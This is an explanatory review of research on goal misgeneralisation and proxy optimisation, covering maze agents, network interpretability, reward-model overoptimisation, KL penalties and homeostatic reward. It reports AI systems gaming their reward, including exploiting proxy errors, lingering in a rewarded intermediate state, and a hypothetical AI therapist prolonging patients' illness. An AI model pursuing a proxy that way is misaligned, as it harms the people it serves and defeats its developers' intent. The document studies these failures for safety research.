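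But visual nearness explains only a small part of whether the agent seeks the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner, its usual place in training, matters more. Leaving straight-line distance from the decision square out of the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, while leaving out distance from the corner lowered it to 75.9%. The researchers also checked 13 agents, including the one they studied most closely, whose cheese had appeared in corner regions of different sizes during training. In all 13, the agent was less likely to seek the cheese when it was further from the corner or more steps away. Greater straight-line distance had the same effect in nine agents, no effect in three and a slight opposite effect in one.

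None of these distances affects whether cheese is the right goal, because the agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it was and got nothing for reaching the corner itself. The agent's drives depend on context, as shard theory predicts, but the context that matters is how the maze is laid out and how closely it resembles the training mazes.

The same mismatch occurs in a more complicated world. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the required order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost more and more points, even though it could observe its rewards. Doing nothing would usually have scored better. The presence of a partner triggered the drive to follow, and evidence that following was a mistake did not stop it.

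### Looking inside the maze agent

It isn't obvious that these habits deserve to be called goals. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a mere device following some fixed rule d that links what it observes to what it does. The probability of the path under each explanation is

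p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R), summed over possible goals

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d), summed over possible rules

where η is the prior weight on each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is larger on average. In a small grid, the test worked on paths that the researchers had constructed. A direct route to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times more probable under the first explanation. For an agent that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, the second explanation was slightly better. However, the calculation becomes intractable in anything as complex as the Procgen games, where the researchers instead inferred goals from what the agents did. Shah and colleagues' definition also concerns behaviour and doesn't require a goal to be represented inside the agent.

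Mini and colleagues looked for such a representation. Partway through, the agent's network produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected these grids and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

They then ran the agent in one maze while replacing the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in another. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% indicates that they also carry other information that affects the agent's moves.

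When the researchers set a single value in one of these channels high, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot, the agent often went there. It was harder to steer the agent to spots far from the route to the top right corner, which suggests that it was still drawn to the corner as well as to the false cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also have other mechanisms for seeking cheese.

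One objection to calling these channels a representation of a goal is that they may encode where the agent registers cheese, rather than how strongly it is drawn to cheese. A hungry person and a full one both see the cake on the table, and persuading either of them that it is in another room would change what they do without changing how much they want it.

Another of the paper's experiments supports the objection. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to seek cheese, but in many mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese from view. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese, though it should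 have if the vector set the strength of a motive. In some mazes, however, subtracting the vector had a different effect from hiding the cheese, so it may also do something else.

Why the agent passes up distant cheese matters for whether its drive toward cheese is bounded. If it perceives distant cheese poorly, a more capable network would stop passing it up, but better vision would change nothing if the agent already sees the cheese well and the corner attracts it more. The channels that track cheese respond to cheese in unfamiliar places, which favours the second explanation, but the experiments don't settle the question.

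### Several targets in one network

Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests, requires an agent to collect up to three keys in a fixed order. The agent needs the blue key to reach the green one, then collects the red one and finally a gem. A small network that had mastered the game kept to this order even in a cross-shaped maze with no locks. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

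In this network, the same channels respond to every key and to the gem, but at different strengths, so none is dedicated to one object as the cheese channels were. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first in only 52%.

Strongly negative values in these channels mark the places the agent still has to visit, and the values rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. Setting the values to zero over one arm of the maze made the agent avoid that arm, whichever object it contained. The targets compete through a single shared map, so there is no separate "blue key drive" that a developer could find and remove. The evidence comes from one game and mostly from one saved version of the network. Many of the larger adjustments also produced values that the network would rarely reach in normal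 play.

### What happens to old goals

Developers often train a system on one task and then another, which raises the question of whether the second goal replaces the first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

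Training had not prepared the agents for these choices, but their preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the object pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Agents usually kept their first goal after a second round of training and added the new one to it. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Agents whose goals had covered more colours and shapes pursued a wider range of objects.

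When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference also limited how strongly the agent learned the new one. An agent that learned to seek a red diamond and then a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model of training. In its plainest version, each colour and shape has a weight, and the value *v* of an object is the sum of its two weights. The probability that the agent goes to the object is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), and training changes both weights at a rate proportional to

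(1 − τ*v*) p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) makes updates shrink in the simplest policy-gradient methods. The other factor stops training when *v* reaches 1/τ. The constant τ allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. The researchers' best estimate of τ was about 0.7, which means training stops when *v* reaches about 1.43.

If all weights start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond weights of 0.72 each. A red cross is already worth 0.72 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.72, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.07, diamond stays at 0.72 and cross gets 0.36, half of what it would have gained from a fresh start. The red diamond is now worth 1.79 and the red cross 1.43, so this agent would prefer its old goal even though its latest training rewarded only the new one.

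Real agents learn some features more easily than others, and the full model accounts for this. It correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last goal and 87.1% for a version that left out the order of the goals. Which goals the agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order.

In the model, training saturation limits how much value an object acquires while it is the training goal, but it also preserves old drives. Later training stops once the new behaviour is reliable enough, and the weight on diamonds never changes because no diamond appears during that training. A developer who watched the agent only in its latest task would see no sign that the old drive remained.

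Predicting which features an agent will learn to favour is harder. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced agents more than colour did, and crosses had an especially strong influence. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured red much more than diamonds. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to seek a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

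### Restraint that training moves elsewhere

Context can also confine good behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an artificial case using small language models in place of maze agents. They treat a model as a mixture of policies,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

where x is the prompt, y the response and each weight *w* the probability of using that policy. Suppose reinforcement learning changes only the weights. If the weights come from adjustable scores in the usual way, each policy's score grows at the rate

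wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The policies that do best in training take over, however they behave elsewhere. When several are equally good in training, those that start with more weight pull further ahead.

To test this, the researchers labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on examples of two characters, one that answered A questions and refused B questions, and one that did the reverse. The model learned to imitate each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though they differed from the A questions only in their label. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect.

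A second experiment used years as labels. Its three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant. Each round moved the boundary of the good behaviour but did not remove it, and accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

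The researchers deliberately created the failure, so the result shows that such a failure can occur, but not how often it would arise by itself. The effect did persist in several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets of questions came from different tests instead of carrying artificial labels.

### From mazes to larger systems

The small agents in Keys and Chests went wrong because their training never included a surplus of keys. A larger system whose training left out the same situations would get no more guidance from its reward than they did. More varied training helped the agents in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld because it included cases in which pursuing the two goals earned different rewards.

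When reward is consistent with several goals, which one a system learns depends on its architecture and earlier training. The small agents are a poor guide to what other systems would learn. Most are convolutional networks, which are designed for images, so position, colour and shape unsurprisingly affect them strongly. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once. All the maze agents that Mini and colleagues examined came from the same set of training runs.

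The agents also had no way to reconsider what they were doing. They learned from pixels and rewards, without the knowledge of keys and chests that a language model gets from text. A language model might recognise that a spare key is useless and leave it, which would make its drives better bounded than the maze agent's. But it could also use that knowledge to look for keys in places where an agent acting on reflex would never go.

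## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder?

The game-playing agents had little ability to search for new ways to get what they pursued. This limitation can hide a fault in a goal, because a system that makes only small improvements to its proxy may never reach the point where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when the optimisation never stops.

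### A proxy that leaves things out

In their model, the state of the world is a list of numerical attributes, each with a lower bound, and a person's utility rises with every one of them. A state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Cost also rises with each attribute, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy based on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

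Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system counts only revenue and engagement, so its proxy rises throughout as it shifts towards them. The total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

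Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by slightly reducing an unnamed attribute and using the freed resources to increase a named one. The proof requires the proxy to keep rising with each named attribute, but it can rise slowly. A satiable drive with the function 1 − e^(−x), like the one for sugar in the earlier example, therefore gives no protection in this model if it is the system's only drive. Further increases in x eventually add very little to the score, but they always add something, and no other drive opposes them.

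Their second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level *u*, the states that are within the resource limits and at least as good as *u*, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes, must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limits or makes the world worse than *u*. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every *u*, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to *u* or below, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound.

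Ordinary diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of another unit never falls below some positive amount. Diminishing returns here means that, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of cost never rises and shrinks towards zero.

### How far the theorem reaches

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. His example has two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true value is *x* + *y*. Neither good can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. If the world starts with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each,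 true value rises from 4 to 4.25, because there was less beauty to lose.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. We could squash the values in this example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The condition would then fail, but optimising the proxy would still lead to the same corner.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state has some unnamed feature above its minimum. If it holds, optimising the proxy can't reach a best state, because doing so drives all the unnamed features to their minimum. Actual Balance requires that some unnamed feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it is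 today.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it already follows from the first theorem that the feature will reach its minimum. But it turns an abstract dispute into a question about particular goods. We can ask, for example, whether any amount of what a proxy counts would make up for having as little human freedom as possible, and for some goods the answer is clearly no.

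These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm occurs. They also assume a system that completely maximises its proxy, and the maze and arcade agents did not come close to maximising any goal completely. If training produces only loose tendencies, the theorems describe what those tendencies might become under much more optimisation, rather than what the trained system will do.

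Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the robot leave the attributes outside the proxy unchanged. Alternatively, the designers can regularly change the proxy so that it includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources used. In the recommender example, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement, and the designers should change it when all four attributes reach 5. Changing the proxy works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

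Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure everything that matters, when they use proxies because they can't. He prefers to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to know if the harm shows up late or has several possible causes.

### Ten units and two goods

A smaller example shows what a proxy must contain for one good to protect another. Suppose a system divides ten units of a resource between *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is ln *x* + ln *y*. The best split is five each, worth 3.22. The table gives the outcome for several proxies.

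| Proxy | Final split (*x*, *y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| ln *x* | approaches 10, 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* | 9, 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 ln *x* + 0.01 ln *y* | 9.9, 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* | 10, 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* | 10, 0 | falls without limit |

The first proxy leaves out *y*. True value falls to −0.01 when *x* reaches 9.9 and to −2.30 at 9.99. This is an instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem if we treat ln *x* and ln *y* as the attributes.

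The second proxy gives *y* far too little weight, but the system still stops at a tolerable point. It values another unit of *x* at 0.9/*x* and another unit of *y* at 0.1/*y*. The value of another unit of *y* grows without limit as *y* shrinks, and the two values are equal when *x* is 9 and *y* is 1. Greater resources don't make the distortion worse in this case. With a thousand units to divide, the system would still give *y* a tenth of them, and true value would still be 1.02 below the best available.

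The last two proxies also include *y*, but only linearly. A unit of *y* is worth the same to the system whether *y* is plentiful or almost gone, so the system always gives up *y* for *x*, even when the weights are nearly equal. *y* can still go to zero if its value levels off. If the system valued *y* at 0.1(1 − e^(−y)) and *x* at 0.9*x*, the first small amount of *y* would add only a ninth as much value as the same amount of *x*, and the system would again reduce *y* to zero.

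A neglected goal therefore restrains a proxy only if the system represents that goal and values it much more when it is scarce. This is a demanding requirement for competing drives. An AI with a faint concern for people might preserve much of what they need if that concern became urgent as their situation worsened, but it might protect nothing if the concern stayed equally faint.

### Measuring overoptimisation

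Researchers can measure how a real proxy fails by studying language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used models from the GPT-3 family to measure what happens as this optimisation continues.

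"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiment then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

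They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy π had moved from the original policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over possible answers y

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. For best-of-*n* they used the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. With *d* as the square root of KL, and the initial gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

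best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold score, α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance, though its formula probably fails very close to the start.

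The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

A language model policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. At these sizes, the more capable policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy's errors. This comparison covers only two old models, so it is weak evidence about what far more capable ones would do.

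The falling gold scores also rule out the simplest account of the proxy's errors, that they are independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score. If that were so, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, and only half of any gain would be real, but the true score would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something else was going wrong.

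### What more data buys

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Others reduced the damage by combining several reward models. Aouad and colleagues themselves ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

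σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and *p* the chance that an answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further optimisation can't be expected to help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

To test the part of the formula that concerns data, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons (M) from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score each proxy could achieve grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two logarithmic forms is right. Growth is slow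 under either one. Over this 500-fold increase in M, √(ln M) rises by only 40%.

The bound limits how much optimisation can help, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm follows when developers exceed the budget. In both studies another AI model judged true quality, so the measured losses are declines in that model's ratings.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The successful forecast by Gao and colleagues is a partial counterexample. But they could fit their curve because they had gold scores for every policy, and they extended it only to more of the same kind of optimisation. Developers with such a reliable measure of what they wanted would have less need for a proxy.

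Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a similar pattern from theory in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends to cause catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capabilities to the right degree produces valuable outcomes. On this account the danger comes from competence, so a system's good record at lower capability is weak evidence of how it will behave when it is more capable.

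### Penalties for moving away

Developers commonly restrain a policy by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the proxy reward. The system then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where *r* is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Answers that the original model would almost never give therefore need a very high reward to become common.

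In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty stopped the policy sooner but didn't lead to better answers. They caution that this result may depend on the details of their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely, depending on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, then weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the original model.

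A calculation shows why. Suppose a policy makes some rare group of answers more common, so that it gives one of them 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. If the group originally had probability *q*, the divergence is

0.001 ln(0.001/q) + 0.999 ln(0.999/(1 − q))

With normally distributed errors, the probability that the proxy overrates an answer by more than ten standard deviations is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Shifting 0.1% of the policy's answers to this group increases the divergence by 0.045 and the average proxy reward by only about 0.01. With λ = 1, the divergence penalty is therefore larger than the gain in reward.

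Suppose instead that errors larger than *t* occur with probability 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹², and their average size is two million. The same shift incurs a penalty of 0.02 and adds about 2,000 to the average proxy reward. The policy still gives its usual answers 99.9% of the time, so if the overrated answers are otherwise ordinary, the true quality of its answers hardly changes. Going further into the tail raises the reward much faster than the penalty, because the penalty depends only on the logarithm of how rare the answers were.

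The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is a concern mainly for other sources of reward. They point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. One plausible case is a trading agent rewarded for its recorded profit, since a single accounting error can be enormous. Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. The gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, but they would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been light-tailed and independent of the gold score.

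### Rewards that treat means as ends

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she chooses them for her health and dislikes the taste, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will serve her more of them.

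They use a world with three states to show how much damage a small confusion of this kind can do. The system spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state, worth −1. It can stay in that state indefinitely or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount, and then return to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point, a hundredth of the goal's value, for the intermediate state instead of −1. Completing cycles earns 101 proxy points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while sitting in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, where its true score is −1 per step,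 the worst possible result.

Standard reward learning can produce such a bonus unintentionally. People comparing two short clips naturally prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the learning algorithm treats their choices as judgements only of what happened in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from single-step comparisons, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant, so it rewards being close to success.

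In an earlier experiment with a learned reward, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung instead of going on. Agents also pursued a means as an end in the experiments with shields and keys, but there the reward was correct and the error arose only in the policy.

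The three-state result depends on two features of the environment: the system can't reach the valuable state often, and it can easily stay in or return to a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues expect many realistic settings to share these features but prove their theorem only for the three-state example. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist might keep prompting brief successes without ever building up to a cure.

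### Ceilings and thresholds

Several of these failures depend on a reward that keeps increasing, which developers can cap. In the three-state world, giving the intermediate bonus only once per cycle removes the incentive to stay in the intermediate state. In the heavy-tailed example, capping the proxy's errors at 10 limits the gain in average reward from shifting towards million-point errors to less than 0.01, too little to outweigh the penalty of 0.02.

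But a ceiling limits only how much reward a single error can bring. It doesn't remove the errors below it or limit how often the system produces them. In the same example, 1% of answers have errors of at least 10, and all of them now get the maximum reward. A policy that always gave such answers would raise its average reward by about 8 at a penalty of 4.6, so the system would still exploit these errors.

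A ceiling also works much better when the system has another goal. Suppose that in the ten-unit example the proxy is the smaller of *x* and 5. The system is then indifferent between all splits that give *x* at least 5, and true value could be anything from 3.22 downwards. If we add 0.01*y*, the system chooses exactly five each. Without a ceiling on the proxy, the same straight-line term did not help even at a weight of 0.49. The ceiling has to be in the right place, though. If it were at 9, the system would give *y* only 1, and true value would be 2.20.

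Constrained RLHF, an approach from Moskovitz and colleagues, sets a separate threshold for each component of a reward. With a fixed weighted sum, a system can make up for a poor score on one component with an excessive score on another. A threshold removes the incentive to push a component beyond the range in which it is a useful proxy.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, base a general theory on thresholds. They represent what developers want as a large collection of requirements. Each requirement specifies a loss (a measure of how badly the system does), a set of situations in which to measure it, and the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. Improving on a requirement the system already meets does not reduce this probability.

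They illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. One model predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than another but responds worse to hazards. Because hazards are rare, it may still have the better average score. With separate thresholds for ordinary roads and hazards, improving imitation on ordinary roads beyond the required level can't make up for failing the hazard requirement.

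Thresholds also make the system easier to check. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to detect any system that violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. They can draw 120 new requirements at random, test the system on 35 new examples for each, and accept it only if it passes all 120. One of the paper's theorems implies that a system that bad would pass at most 5% of the time. The test takes 4,200 examples, regardless of the system's size or complexity.

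The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that developers included in the collection. If they leave out something that matters, the proxy is incomplete in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, though a thresholded proxy gives the system no reason to take ever more resources from whatever was left out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to satisfy others.

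Capping the reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce a capped drive. In Keys and Chests, for example, the agent hoarded spare keys. A system can learn to stop at a threshold only if it often reaches that threshold in training and has something better to do from there. Unlike a reward that stays flat beyond the threshold, one that falls after a target level discourages excess.

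## Can learning systems be made to stop at enough?

Hunger and thirst are the most familiar drives that stop once satisfied. Food rewards a hungry animal strongly and a full one weakly or not at all, because the brain's reward for eating depends on the state of the body. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, an essay that treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, describes this rule as "eating-when-hungry is good", one of dozens of innate rewards. Rewards in AI training often have no such condition. For example, an arcade game can give the same reward for a coin whether the player already has one or a thousand.

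### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this observation into a formal theory. They describe the body by a list of levels, such as glucose and temperature, each with a target. If *h* is a level and *h*\* its target, the body's imbalance is

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

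where the exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply imbalance grows with distance from the targets. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the imbalance:

reward = D before − D after

Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", but it measures the body's need at one moment, whereas a learned drive is a lasting tendency.

Suppose food is the only need, its target is 5, and D is the squared distance from the target (*n* = 2, *m* = 1). At level 0, one unit of food reduces D from 25 to 16, so it is worth 9. The next three units are worth 7, 5 and 3. At level 4 a unit is worth 1, and at level 5 it is worth −1 because it takes the animal past its target. The animal can therefore stop at 5 without anything else competing with its appetite.

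The five units that take the animal from 0 to 5 earn 25 in total, and it can't earn more by repeating the trip. If it starves itself back to 0 for the pleasure of another meal, it loses 25 on the way down and regains 25 on the way up. The same holds if it overeats and then waits for the excess to wear off. More generally, if an animal discounts future reward by a factor γ at each step, the discounted rewards add up to

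D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting imbalance D₀ is fixed, so an animal that maximises its reward also minimises its discounted imbalance. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence and point out that it depends on discounting. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last levels of imbalance, so an animal could stray dangerously far from its targets without losing any total reward, as long as it eventually came back. With γ = 0.9, losing 25 at one step and regaining it at the next leaves a net loss of 2.5.

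Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with *n* > *m* > 1, which allow one need to reduce the reward for meeting another. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a single need still gives the squared distance. But if an animal at food level 0 is equally short of water, its first unit of food brings a reward of about 5.7 instead of 9.

### Judging how full one is

An animal can stop at the right point only if it knows roughly how close it is to that point. A meal takes time to change the body, so the theory assumes that animals estimate its effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin use errors in this estimate to explain why animals overeat very palatable food. On this account, the appetite for sweet food has a limit, but taste is a poor guide to how close the animal is to reaching it.

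Animals also learn to correct imbalances before they occur. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue, which kept it near the target only while the cue reliably predicted alcohol.

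The value of a learned action also has to change with the body's needs. A rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry should value pressing it less once the rat is full. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the brain might make this adjustment. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt. Dopamine is a chemical involved in reward learning, and its response to salt depends on both the taste and the body's need for sodium.

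### Rewards that bypass the body

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found a reward with no obvious point of satisfaction. According to *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats*, their rats kept returning to the part of a box where the pair had electrically stimulated reward-related regions of the rats' brains. Olds and Milner then let the rats work for the stimulation, for example by pressing a lever.

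The effect is especially strong in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway through the brain's reward system. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure shocks from an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulates it. With continuous access, they may press for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion. The review also relays an unpublished account of a macaque that gripped its control so tightly that the experimenter couldn't pry it loose. A mechanic at the air-force base hosting the experiment eventually solved the problem with a motor built to retract aircraft landing gear.

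In the theory's terms, the electrode delivers the reward without reducing D, so nothing makes the next press less attractive. If each press gives a reward of 9, three presses give 27, more than the 25 that a starving animal could get from its entire meal. The appetite may even grow, since *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a "priming effect" in which recent stimulation makes a rat work harder for more.

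Food and stimulation also differ as rewards. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* compared the two in choice tasks. The rats learned to work for stimulation while they had unlimited food, and the experimenters then restricted their diet to keep them at about 90% of their normal weight. The rats chose more consistently and accurately when they worked for stimulation than for food. One plausible reason is that food, unlike stimulation, loses value over a session.

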